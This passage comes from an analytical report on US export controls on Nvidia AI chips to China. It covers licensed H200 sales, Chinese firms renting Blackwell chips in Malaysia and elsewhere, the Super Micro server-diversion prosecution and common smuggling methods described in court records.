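This reasoning is sensible where Chinese customers can choose freely between Nvidia and Huawei, but Beijing did not let them. It steered companies towards Chinese chips for inference and allowed limited numbers of H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest. Huawei therefore kept much of its protected market even when Washington was willing to allow sales. According to a note in Roy (2026), *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time, had already said in effect that China was outmanoeuvring the policy by "rejecting" the H200.

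Huawei also seems to have more orders than it can fill, so in the short term an H200 probably adds to China's computing power without taking much revenue from Huawei. The argument that sales keep Chinese developers using CUDA is better, because that effect would last for years, but it would require large and dependable sales, and ten thousand chips per company are unlikely to be enough.

### The case against

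The committee argued that licensed sales help Chinese labs until domestic chips are good enough. It quoted Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association: "The purpose of importing is to catch up better." If that is the plan, China will stop buying once its own chips are good enough, and the United States will have helped it reach that point.

The committee also argued that every H200 sent to China takes parts away from data centres in the United States and allied countries. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, and both were in short supply. All three major memory makers had warned that demand in 2026 would exceed what they could produce. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were reportedly asking one of them, Micron, for as much memory as it could deliver at any price.

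BIS's supply certification only partly addresses this, because Nvidia can promise not to delay its own American customers but cannot guarantee that a competitor needing the same memory won't be delayed.

The unconfirmed stockpile of 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would be about a tenth of the AI chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. The H200 has roughly the same processing power as the H100, so the stockpile would also have about two thirds of the processing power of Huawei's output for the year. The loss to American buyers would be noticeable but modest, while the gain to China would be large. The committee's argument about helping Chinese labs is therefore stronger than its argument about scarcity. As long as the chips stay in a warehouse, though, nobody benefits from the memory and packaging used to make them.

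Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also opposes selling powerful chips to China, though he too has a commercial interest in the matter.

### Whether legal sales reduce smuggling

In principle, licensed sales should take customers away from smugglers. A company that can buy H200s openly does not risk losing a shipment or going without technical support, so it has little reason to pay extra for smuggled ones. If licensed chips were arriving in large numbers, the black-market price should fall.

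By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier, according to one of AsiaOne's unnamed sources. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) cites a university procurement result from the same month that listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each. Eight at that price would cost about 3.5 million yuan. The server's other parts probably don't account for the whole difference, so the tripling may overstate the rise in what buyers actually paid.

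Even if the rise is real, too few licensed chips arrived to test whether legal sales affect smuggling. The shortage of licensed chips pushed buyers towards intermediaries, which suggests that legal and unofficial supply compete. If Beijing had let in several hundred thousand H200s, the unofficial price would probably have dropped.

The benefit would have been mostly limited to H200s and older chips. Sellers were asking more than 20 million yuan for a server with Blackwell chips, over three times the price of an H200 server, and BIS was not licensing Blackwell chips for China at all. A lab that needs Blackwell chips might settle for H200s if they are cheap and plentiful, but one trying to match the best American models has good reason to keep looking for Blackwells. Military users cannot get a licence for either chip, and small companies may struggle to meet licence conditions that are easier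 for a company like Alibaba.

Beijing's limits may also have created a new kind of smuggling. Small numbers of H200s reportedly entered the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes. Bringing in a chip this way might break Chinese import rules but not American ones, if the chip left the United States under a valid licence and reached the customer named on it. If the intermediary sold it to someone else, that would be diversion, even though BIS had approved the chip for China.

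## Computing power rented outside China

In April 2026, a Chinese company that could not realistically buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips could still rent thousands of them in Malaysia or Singapore without asking the US government for permission. The House Select Committee on China called restrictions on using AI chips through the cloud "non-existent".

The licence requirement applied when a chip was moved or transferred to a new holder, but a rented chip stays with the data centre's operator, and the customer receives only the results. The rule about the buyer's headquarters did not cover rentals either, because the customer buys no chips. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, would have needed a licence to have a Blackwell server delivered to its subsidiary in Singapore, but not to rent the same server from a Singaporean company.

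The rules were therefore stricter for the weaker chip. Nvidia had to meet all the licence conditions to sell H200s to a company in Shanghai, but the same company could sign a rental contract to use a Blackwell chip in Malaysia with more than twice the H200's processing power.

Some of this renting may have been illegal, although the committee's wording implies that it was all legal. Nvidia said in March that the rules allowed it "by design", and Moolenaar later called it a loophole. But when BIS restricted the practice in November, it also made claims about whether earlier rentals were legal. Morrison Foerster considers those claims "contestable". BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes the old licence requirement as covering chips exported "for" companies with Chinese parents. Read broadly, that could include chips for a data centre that someone else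 owns but builds to a Chinese customer's order.

### How the arrangement works

A typical deal would go roughly like this:

1. A Chinese company agrees to rent a fixed amount of computing power, often for several years.
2. An operator with no Chinese parent company orders the servers. It may borrow most of the money, using the rental contract to reassure lenders.
3. The supplier ships the servers to Malaysia. In April 2026 it needed no licence for that.
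4. The operator installs the servers in a data centre and connects them to each other.
5. The Chinese company's engineers log in over the internet, upload their data and programs, and train a model.
6. They copy the finished model to China, or leave it on the rented chips to serve customers.

Distance makes little difference to training. The chips exchange enormous amounts of data over cables inside the data centre, while the engineers mostly send instructions and check progress. The finished model is a file of weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes a terabyte, which a fast business connection of 10 gigabits a second could carry to China in about 15 minutes. The unenforced AI Diffusion Rule included controls on some model weights.

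### ByteDance and Aolani Cloud

The committee's main example came from a *Wall Street Journal* report of 12 March 2026. According to Tanna and Christy's summary for Reuters, ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian operator, to install about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia. The hardware would probably cost more than $2.5 billion. Aolani said it was operating about $100 million worth of hardware at the time.

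TechRepublic's *ByteDance's $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* reports that the plan involved 500 of Nvidia's NVL72 systems, each a cabinet of linked servers containing 72 chips, for a total of 36,000 chips. That works out at about $5 million a cabinet, or $70,000 a chip including the rest of the equipment. The chips would have the processing power of somewhat more than 80,000 H100s. Huawei would need about five weeks to make chips with the same total processing power, based on Epoch AI's estimate of its 2026 production.

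The $2.5 billion ByteDance figure is the expected cost of equipment for data centres in Malaysia. It is unrelated to the $2.5 billion in the Justice Department case, which is the approximate value of Super Micro servers that prosecutors say a Southeast Asian company bought as part of a scheme to divert servers to China. Alperovitch's written testimony mentions both matters, so they are easy to confuse.

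Aolani's sudden growth has an ordinary explanation, although it looks suspicious. A small operator can borrow a lot if a company as large as ByteDance has promised to pay rent for years. But an operator with one dominant customer has little reason to question what that customer is doing.

Aolani bought its servers from Aivres, according to The Standard's *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports*. McGuire identifies Aivres as the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. Aivres could buy Nvidia's chips without a licence because it was in the United States. Aivres could therefore assemble the servers, Singapore-founded Aolani could own them, and ByteDance could use them, all without a licence application. Nvidia reportedly had no objection.

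The committee wrote as though ByteDance was already "deploying" the 36,000 chips, but the newspaper had described a plan that might not go ahead. The plan's progress since then is unclear. In September, Aolani (2026) announced a deal with Nvidia to install 22,000 newer Blackwell chips in Malaysia and the Philippines in early 2027, which would bring its total to more than 48,000. That leaves roughly 26,000 other chips, well short of the 36,000 in the March reports. The ByteDance project may have shrunk, or Aolani may not have counted all of it.

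Aolani expected to keep growing. In October it signed letters of intent for another 500 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia, compared with about 80 megawatts committed for 2026, according to Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026). At the chip density in its September announcement, 500 megawatts would be enough for about 240,000 chips. However, a letter of intent is usually not a firm order, and the rules changed a month later.

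ByteDance planned to use the Malaysian chips for AI research outside China and to meet demand from customers around the world. Serving customers abroad is less concerning than training a model that ByteDance could take back to China, but the company could switch the chips from one use to the other without moving them.

### Alibaba, Tencent and the size of the market

Alibaba reportedly trained its latest Qwen models in Southeast Asian data centres to access Nvidia chips. The committee did not say how many chips were involved, so this example doesn't show how much computing power companies got this way.

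*China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) reports that ByteDance also rented chips outside Southeast Asia, in Norway, from the British operator Nscale. The contract was with Spring, a Singaporean subsidiary that provided 73 percent of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale did not directly mention ByteDance in its filings for an American stock-market listing. ByteDance was also discussing capacity in Indonesia, according to The Decoder.

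The best available estimate of the total comes from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. In October 2026 it forecast that chips in overseas data centres could provide about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. The forecast predates the change in the law, but it suggests that renting is far more important than licensed H200 sales, which had brought only tens of thousands of chips into mainland China.

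### Renting, hidden ownership and diversion

To an outsider, two illegal arrangements can look much like renting computing power. In one, a Chinese company secretly controls the data centre's operator. The chips may never leave Malaysia, but the original sale needed a licence because the buyer's real parent was Chinese. In the other, the data centre holds the chips only until someone sends them to China.

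| | Operator's real parent | Where the chips end up | Licence needed in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary renting | Not Chinese | Malaysia | Generally none |
| Hidden ownership | Chinese | Malaysia | For the sale to the operator |
| Diversion | Chinese or not | China | For the shipment to China |

An inspector could detect diversion by counting the servers, but detecting hidden ownership requires examining who owns, finances and directs the operator. Having genuine Chinese customers does not rule out either problem. Megaspeed, a Singaporean operator, had Alibaba as its first major customer, and McGuire says it bought billions of dollars' worth of chips without a licence because "on paper" it was Singaporean. American officials suspect that it passed Nvidia chips to China.

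A chip's physical location can be more revealing. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that two Chinese companies installed Blackwell chips at a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder. Neither renting abroad nor a licensed sale can explain why Blackwell chips would be in Shanghai.

Aolani said that it followed all export rules and wanted to serve many companies in Asia and elsewhere. The Reuters report on its work with ByteDance did not accuse it of hiding a Chinese owner or sending chips to China. Its small size, rapid growth and large Chinese customer would be good reasons to check the company, but many legitimate start-ups in this business share these features.

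### Should renting count as exporting?

The committee wanted the law to treat remote access as an export. If the aim is to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips, the location of the chips hardly matters, because a model trained in Malaysia is as capable as the same model trained in Shanghai. BIS eventually agreed, calling its November restriction a "logical extension" of the rules on sales.

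The committee proposed attaching conditions to chips in data centres abroad and placing restrictions on the people running data centres in the United States. It also wanted Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act to remove any doubt about BIS's authority. Alperovitch asked for "know your customer" rules, which would require cloud companies to establish who is really renting from them.

The committee also applied this argument to American AI models. In its view, answering questions from a user in China can amount to an export if the model is capable enough. This is a much larger step than controlling chip rentals because it could affect ordinary chatbot use, whereas only a few companies rent thousands of chips to train a model.

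One objection is that rentals are hard to police. A Chinese company can sign through a foreign subsidiary, as ByteDance did in Norway, or rent from someone who rents from the operator. It can also divide its work among several data centres. Inspectors visiting a site could not see who was using the servers, so they would need contracts, payment records and login data, much of which foreign companies hold.

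This objection is strongest for small rentals. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips working together, a great deal of electricity and a customer able to pay hundreds of millions of dollars. An operator would probably have some idea who that customer is. A control aimed at large clusters would miss some users but could block the most important deals.

Nvidia objected mainly that it would lose business. It said that supplying clouds outside controlled countries would bring "tens of billions of dollars" and well-paid jobs to the United States. Nvidia may lose little in the short term, because other customers want more AI chips than it can make. Operators that have already bought chips for Chinese customers are at greater risk. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, describes Chinese companies as the dominant customers in Southeast Asia's rental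 market, and expects the people who financed the data centres to lose out along with them.

Malaysia has particular reason to worry. It attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026 (Mustaffa, 2026, *Sudden chill amid a boom*), and some of the projects depended on demand from Chinese AI companies.

Restrictions could also push customers towards non-American suppliers. Switching to a European or Asian cloud company would achieve little if it used Nvidia chips, because American export law can still apply to them. Switching to Chinese chips would avoid the restrictions, and it would help Huawei in the same way that Nvidia warns of when it defends its sales. But Chinese chips are so scarce that Chinese developers would probably have less computing power for several years.

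There is also a security argument for allowing some renting. If relations worsen, Washington can press an operator in Malaysia to cut off a Chinese customer, but it can do very little about chips already in Shanghai. Banning rentals gives up that influence and may send some customers to smugglers. The argument depends on Washington being willing to act before a customer finishes training, since it cannot take back a model the customer has already copied.

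### How Chinese companies have responded

Pressure on the operators began before the law changed. In early November, Nvidia reportedly told cloud customers to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). Nscale would have failed that test in 2025 if Nvidia had counted Spring as Chinese.

A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence before data centres anywhere in the world can provide large amounts of computing power to companies with Chinese parents. A few hundred B200s are enough to exceed the threshold. BIS will consider applications case by case, so the rule does not automatically end every contract.

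Tencent's president, Martin Lau, had told investors the day before that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the timing of the company's next models. Alibaba said it might have to change some of its plans for data centres abroad but was still assessing the effects. Both statements appear in an Associated Press report, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026), whose author is not the Kyle Chan who testified at the hearing. Lau expected Chinese companies to rely on domestic chips in the longer term. His warning to investors about product delays is fairly good evidence that Tencent was using rented chips for important work, although companies have reasons to exaggerate both the harm from foreign rules and their ability to cope.

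The rental market reacted within days. Asian data centres began looking for American customers, and the price of renting Nvidia's B300, a newer Blackwell chip, fell (Stan, 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers*). This is what one would expect if Chinese customers were pulling back. Some of the computing power Chinese companies lose may therefore become cheaper for American ones.

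Some Chinese companies still had deals to rent computing power abroad. On 1 December the *Financial Times* reported that Nscale had about $3 billion of such deals, with customers including ByteDance and Tencent. Tencent was due to use 6,000 GB300 chips in Indonesia, according to *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), AIAIAI.FYI's summary of the newspaper's report. That would be far above the threshold, so Nscale would need a licence to go ahead.

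ByteDance may keep more of its rented capacity than its rivals, because BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what users see on services such as TikTok. The exemption also creates a new problem for inspectors, who would have to verify that chips rented for recommendations are not being used to train other models. Operators already serving Chinese customers have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

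## The $2.5 billion Justice Department case

In the criminal case that Moolenaar cited, prosecutors say the servers themselves went to China, unlike rented chips, which stay outside the country. They charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer: a co-founder, a manager in its Taiwan office and a contractor.

The case began with an indictment, a grand jury's formal accusation. Prosecutors filed it under seal in Manhattan's federal court on 17 March 2026 and it became public two days later, according to Nonproarchive's summary of the document, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). The contractor pleaded guilty in October. The charges against the two company insiders are still unproven. The co-founder denies them and is awaiting trial, and as of October the manager had not appeared in court.

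### The defendants

Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a 71-year-old American citizen, founded Super Micro in 1993 with Charles Liang, who still runs it, and Liang's wife, Sara Liu. Liaw left around the time of an accounting investigation by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). He returned as an outside consultant in May 2021, became a senior vice president, and rejoined the board in December 2023, according to Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*. Prosecutors say the scheme began around October 2023, before he rejoined the board.

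Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, 53, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, 44, are citizens of Taiwan. Prosecutors describe Chang as a general manager in Super Micro's Taiwan office, while the company calls him a sales manager. Sun was a contractor for the company, and prosecutors call him a broker and "fixer" who helped arrange the orders and hide where the servers went.

Authorities arrested Liaw and Sun in California on 19 March, the day the indictment became public. Chang was a fugitive. Liaw resigned from the board the next day. On 1 April, Liaw and Sun pleaded not guilty before Judge Edgardo Ramos, and Liaw went free on a $5 million bond, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty to smuggling billions of dollars of Nvidia*.

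### The charges

Each defendant faced the same three counts in March:

- conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act, with a maximum sentence of 20 years
- conspiring to smuggle goods from the United States, with a maximum of five years
- conspiring to defraud the United States, with a maximum of five years

The maximums add up to 30 years, but the judge would decide the actual sentences, which are usually well below the maximum.

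Because these are all conspiracy charges, prosecutors must prove that the defendants agreed to break the law and meant to do it. They don't have to prove that Liaw handled a server himself, or exactly how many servers reached China. For the export control count, they must also show that a defendant acted wilfully, which roughly means knowing that the conduct was illegal. An executive would not be guilty if they believed that Company-1, the unnamed Southeast Asian buyer, was keeping the servers.

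The offence of defrauding the United States covers both stealing public money and using deceit to obstruct a government agency's work. In this case the agency is presumably the Commerce Department.

The case is in Manhattan, although the executive is Californian and the servers went from Taiwan to Southeast Asia. The connection appears to be Company-1's payments, which prosecutors allege passed through financial institutions in the court's district, according to Nonproarchive.

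### The alleged route

Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang, working with brokers who had customers in China, told executives at Company-1 to order servers from Super Micro in Company-1's name. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in Southeast Asia. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The indictment covers servers with Nvidia's H100, H200 and newer B200 chips.

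Neither the defendants nor Super Micro had a licence to send these servers to China. Sales to genuine Southeast Asian buyers generally didn't require one, so the alleged scheme depended on Company-1 appearing to be the end user. The defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly produced false records to create that impression, and later set up non-working replicas of the servers for inspectors.

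The Department of Justice also alleges that the conspirators used encrypted messaging apps to discuss how many servers to order, where in China to send them and how to keep Super Micro's compliance staff from finding out. If prosecutors can show that Liaw took part in those conversations, he would struggle to argue that he thought the servers were staying in Southeast Asia. The best-known evidence, security camera footage of men preparing the replicas, implicates him much less, because prosecutors say it shows Sun and an unnamed broker.

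### Who Company-1 and its customers might be

US officials have not publicly named Company-1. In May 2026, Hawkins and Lindberg's *US said to suspect Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* identified it as OBON Corp, a Bangkok company, and reported that Alibaba was one of several final customers, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. The prosecutors' office and BIS declined to comment, and the reporters could not reach OBON.

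Trade records that Hawkins and Lindberg examined offer some independent support for identifying Company-1 as OBON. According to the indictment, Super Micro audited Company-1 and paused its shipments in October 2024. OBON's imports under the trade code for AI servers fell steeply at the same time. They climbed sharply in April and May 2025, when prosecutors say Company-1 was receiving huge quantities of servers.

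The drop in imports is better evidence than the climb. Any Thai buyer had a reason to hurry in spring 2025, because the AI Diffusion Rule was about to require permits for AI chip sales to Thailand. Fewer would have had a reason to stop importing in October 2024. Still, import records can show that servers arrived in Thailand but not that they left for China.

The evidence on Alibaba is weaker because it comes entirely from the unnamed sources. Reuters said in *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) that it could not immediately verify Bloomberg's report. Alibaba said that it had no business relationship with Super Micro, OBON or the brokers in the indictment, and no involvement in the alleged smuggling. A company could have no business relationship with any of them and still receive smuggled servers through a chain of intermediaries.

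Quartz (2026) reports that Alibaba also said its data centres had never used banned Nvidia chips. But Alibaba's spokesperson had not directly answered when Bloomberg's reporters asked whether the company had ever used such chips in China. Alibaba's denial is firm and the claims against it come from anonymous officials or insiders, so it would be premature to treat the company as an established customer. US authorities have not publicly accused Alibaba or OBON of wrongdoing.

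OBON's links to Thailand's national AI programme make the report politically awkward. OBON said in 2024 that it would install Nvidia servers in Bangkok to help launch Siam AI, which became the country's first official Nvidia cloud partner. Siam AI's chief executive had run OBON until at least May 2024. He told the reporters that he left OBON when he launched Siam AI. He also said that Siam AI was not involved in smuggling and imported chips for its own use.

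### What the two sums measure

The $2.5 billion is the total of Company-1's purchases from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least about $510 million worth of American-assembled servers reached China between late April and mid-May 2025. They have not put a value on the rest of what they say reached China.

The total that reached China could lie anywhere between those sums. It is probably well above $510 million, which covers only a few weeks of a scheme that allegedly lasted about two years. Prosecutors also say that "massive quantities" of servers went to China, but they have not publicly alleged that every server Company-1 bought did.

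If Company-1 is OBON, some of the servers may have had a legitimate use. A person familiar with Siam AI told Hawkins and Lindberg that OBON was one of Siam AI's suppliers of AI servers in Thailand. Those servers may not have been Super Micro's, and they may have been a small share of the total. Still, they are a reason not to assume that everything OBON bought ended up in China.

Extrapolating from the $510 million to estimate the rest would also be a mistake. That sum covers roughly three weeks but equals about a fifth of Company-1's purchases over two years. If Company-1 was rushing to buy before the AI Diffusion Rule took effect, as OBON's import records suggest, those weeks were not typical. By comparison, Company-1 brought Super Micro less than $100 million in revenue in the quarter that ended in June 2024.

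The dates are also somewhat uncertain. The Department of Justice wrote that $510 million worth of servers "were diverted to China" in that period. According to Nonproarchive's summary of the indictment, Super Micro sold the servers to Company-1 in that period and they were then diverted, so some may have arrived in China later. This matters to anyone using the figure to estimate how quickly smugglers can move chips, though it hardly affects the seriousness of the charge.

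Much of the press coverage treats the whole $2.5 billion as smuggled goods. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the charge as conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of American AI technology. Gerut writes of an alleged scheme to smuggle $2.5 billion in hardware. The committee also referred to the case by its larger sum, which encourages the same reading. An earlier report by Fortune (2026) is closer to what prosecutors have alleged because it describes $2.5 billion in servers going through a front company in Southeast Asia.

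The committee was using the case to show how many American chips reach China, and for that purpose the difference between $510 million and $2.5 billion is large. The looser wording is still defensible, because a conspiracy charge is about what people agreed to do, and the defendants may have intended to send everything to China.

The Justice Department's two announcements also differ on the number of servers. In the Washington announcement, James Barnacle, who heads the FBI's New York office, accused the defendants of "diverting hundreds of servers". In the New York prosecutors' version, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, he cited "significant quantities of servers". In both, the government alleges that the conspirators set up thousands of dummy servers.

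"Hundreds" of servers is barely plausible for the $510 million, since each would have cost more than half a million dollars. It is not plausible for the full $2.5 billion, which would put the price above $2.5 million each. The vaguer wording in New York may have been a correction. The thousands of dummy servers don't show how many real ones were smuggled, because prosecutors say the conspirators used some of the same dummies to deceive both Super Micro's auditors and the Commerce Department.

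### Whether it would be the largest violation in US history

Some have also claimed that the case would involve the largest export control violation in US history. Whether it would depends on how much of the $2.5 billion in servers reached China, and on whether "largest" refers to the value of the goods or the size of the punishment.

Two earlier cases are useful for comparison. Seagate, an American hard drive maker, settled with BIS in 2023 over unlicensed sales to Huawei. ZTE, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker, pleaded guilty in 2017 after sending American goods to Iran, and paid a further penalty in 2018 for lying to the Commerce Department about disciplining the employees responsible.

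| | Value of the goods | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| ZTE | about $32 million | $892 million in 2017 and $1 billion in 2018, plus $400 million held in escrow |
| Seagate | about $1.1 billion | $300 million |
| Super Micro defendants | at least $510 million alleged, out of $2.5 billion in sales | none by early December 2026 |

The $510 million that prosecutors have specified is less than half of Seagate's total, though the full $2.5 billion is more than twice that total. For the case to exceed Seagate's, prosecutors would need to show that about 44 percent of Company-1's purchases went to China. A share that large seems likely if their account is broadly right, but a conviction alone would not establish it, since a jury can find the defendants guilty of conspiracy without deciding how much they shipped.

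A record penalty is much less likely. Large penalties usually fall on companies, and the defendants are three individuals. The maximum criminal fine under the Export Control Reform Act is $1 million per violation. Even if the court also took the defendants' earnings from the scheme, the total would probably be far less than what ZTE paid. Penalties are also a poor measure of a violation's size. ZTE paid many times the value of the goods, partly because it had obstructed the investigation.

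The value of the goods is not a reliable measure of harm. Seagate sold Huawei more than seven million hard drives, which are ordinary computer parts, but a much smaller shipment of B200s could do more for a Chinese AI lab.

More modest descriptions of the case are easier to defend. Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling, Departs Board* (2026) called it the government's highest-profile crackdown on the alleged smuggling of restricted AI technology to China. Whatever the final dollar figure, the co-founder of a major server maker is a far more prominent defendant than the brokers who usually appear in such cases.

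### Sun's guilty plea

Sun changed his plea on 8 October 2026 and pleaded guilty to four counts, the three he had faced in March and a new one of conspiring to obstruct justice. The new count may relate to a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025, when, according to the indictment, Sun made false statements to an officer about servers that had already gone to China.

The guilty plea is the most important development since the hearing. When Moolenaar cited the case in April, everyone charged either denied the accusations or was missing. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one participant has now admitted helping to divert servers to China. That admission makes it very hard to argue that the whole case is a misunderstanding about paperwork.

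Sun's guilty plea does not prove that Liaw was involved. A conspiracy needs at least two people, but Sun could have conspired with the unnamed broker or with executives at Company-1. American courts do not let jurors treat one defendant's guilty plea as evidence that another is guilty. Prosecutors will probably need Sun to testify if they want to use what he knows against Liaw. Liaw's lawyers could then question whether Sun was lying to get a shorter sentence.

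Sun pleaded guilty in a deal with prosecutors. Any promise to cooperate is not public, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. The sentencing schedule would fit such a promise, because courts often wait to sentence cooperating defendants until they have testified, and Sun is due to be sentenced on 8 September 2027, about six months after Liaw's trial is due to begin. MLex's *Supermicro consultant pleads guilty in US to role in AI server diversion* also notes that the plea came to light only in newly unsealed documents. Neither detail is strong evidence of cooperation, because courts seal documents and delay sentencing for other reasons too.

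### Liaw's trial and Chang's absence

Liaw maintains his innocence. His trial was due to start on 2 November 2026. At a hearing on 10 June, his lawyer said that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, and argued that the company's response could include documents important to the defence. The trial is now due to start in March 2027, according to *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* (Rubenfeld, 2026).

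The subpoena asked for information about Liaw and the others named in the indictment. It suggests that prosecutors were still investigating, since they are not supposed to use a grand jury mainly to prepare for trial on charges they have already brought. They may have been looking into new charges, other people or both. Sun's additional obstruction count is consistent with this, although nothing public connects it to the subpoena. The subpoena does not mean that prosecutors suspect the company.

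Chang has not appeared in court. American courts generally cannot try someone who is absent when the trial begins, so the trial may go ahead without him as a defendant. If he is in Taiwan, bringing him to New York could be difficult because the United States and Taiwan have no extradition treaty. Taiwan is also prosecuting people over AI server exports. Two of the nine people it charged in August were from Super Micro, according to the Associated Press' *Taiwan Charges 9 Over Illegal AI Server Exports to China* (2026).

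### Super Micro's response

Super Micro is not a defendant, and prosecutors have not accused it of wrongdoing. They refer to it only as the "U.S. Manufacturer" and allege that the defendants deceived its compliance staff. The company cut ties with all three men.

In a letter that Supermicro (2026) published in March, Liang wrote that the company appeared to be "a victim of the elaborate schemes" of the people charged. That is consistent with the indictment, but Super Micro also received the money from about $2.5 billion in sales. Jay Clayton, the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, said the scheme's purpose was "to drive sales and generate revenues". Unlike an ordinary victim of fraud, who loses money, Super Micro gained a large customer, though its share price plunged when the charges became public.

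Under American law, a company can be criminally responsible for what its employees do in their jobs if they act at least partly for its benefit. It can be responsible even if deceiving people was not company policy. Prosecutors often decline to charge a company if it cooperates and the employees evaded its controls. Super Micro says it is cooperating.

The company's independent directors led an internal investigation with an outside law firm and forensic accountants. Supermicro (2026) announced the results on 20 August. The investigators examined the transactions in the indictment and a selection of sales to other customers, and found no evidence that "any current member of senior management" had known of the alleged scheme.

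The word "current" excludes Liaw, who was a senior vice president until the indictment. The investigators also did not find that Super Micro had "directly sold" controlled products to "known" restricted buyers or places. Prosecutors do not allege that it did. They allege that the servers reached China indirectly, through a buyer whose real customers the conspirators concealed. The findings and the indictment could therefore both be entirely accurate.

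In May, Liang had told investors that nobody at the company was involved except the people in the indictment. In its August announcement, Super Micro disclosed that it had disciplined or dismissed other employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking company policies or its code of conduct. These statements don't necessarily conflict, since an employee can break a company rule without joining a conspiracy. But Super Micro did not explain in the announcement what the employees had done, so Liang's assurance is hard to assess.

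Mark Newman, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, summarised the company's message to Gerut as "nothing to see here". There is also reason to be cautious about Super Micro's internal investigations. In 2024, after its auditor resigned, the company reviewed 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone there had tried to evade export controls. If the indictment is right, the scheme was already under way. A review of 11 transactions could easily have missed it, particularly if the people running it had falsified the records.

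The August investigation was broader, but it depended on what employees disclosed and the records they had kept. Prosecutors can compel testimony and obtain documents from outside the company. The SEC has also subpoenaed Super Micro for documents about its customers, including the one at the centre of the indictment.

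## How smuggled chips are moved and disguised

The methods that prosecutors describe in the Super Micro case are fairly common. Court records from other cases also describe front companies, false paperwork and shipments routed through Southeast Asia. Each method helps smugglers evade one kind of check but does little against the others. For example, a false label may fool a customs officer, but it can't hide a bank transfer from China.

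The most detailed record of a complete smuggling route comes from Operation Gatekeeper, a U.S. investigation that became public in December 2025. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, pleaded guilty to smuggling. He and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors' claims about them are allegations.

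### A buyer with no obvious link to China

Sellers screen their customers, partly by comparing names with government lists such as the Entity List. Smugglers can get past this check by buying through a front company that isn't listed. Prosecutors in Tampa, Florida, allege that four people used a property company called Janford Realtor to export restricted Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Janford had never completed a property deal, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Screening the name would not reveal that, but a seller might have found out quickly by asking why a property company needed AI chips.

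An American front company can also buy AI chips without any official having to review the sale, because a buyer in Florida needs no export licence to take delivery in Florida. Hsu's shell company in Houston, Hao Global, bought its chips from Lenovo, a computer maker with headquarters in Beijing and North Carolina. The first order was for 60 baseboards, circuit boards that each connect up to eight GPUs, at $10.8 million, according to The Wire China, a news magazine that went through the court papers. Lenovo called it a standard domestic sale to a customer who had lied about his identity and paperwork. The court papers contain no suggestion that Lenovo took part in the smuggling.

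### False end users

Sellers also ask who the end user is, because the buyer may not be the one who uses the chips. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff that the chips in his first order were for a user in the United States, but the real customer was in Shenzhen. For his next order, he named an AI company in Thailand, but the customer was Fortune Global, a logistics company in Hong Kong.

In Singapore, a shell company called Luxuriate Your Life allegedly posed as the end user of Dell and Super Micro servers containing Nvidia chips. The House Select Committee on China says the scheme diverted the servers to China. Singapore police raided 22 locations and arrested nine people. If the allegations are right, the paperwork named a local company for the manufacturers to approve and left out the Chinese customer.

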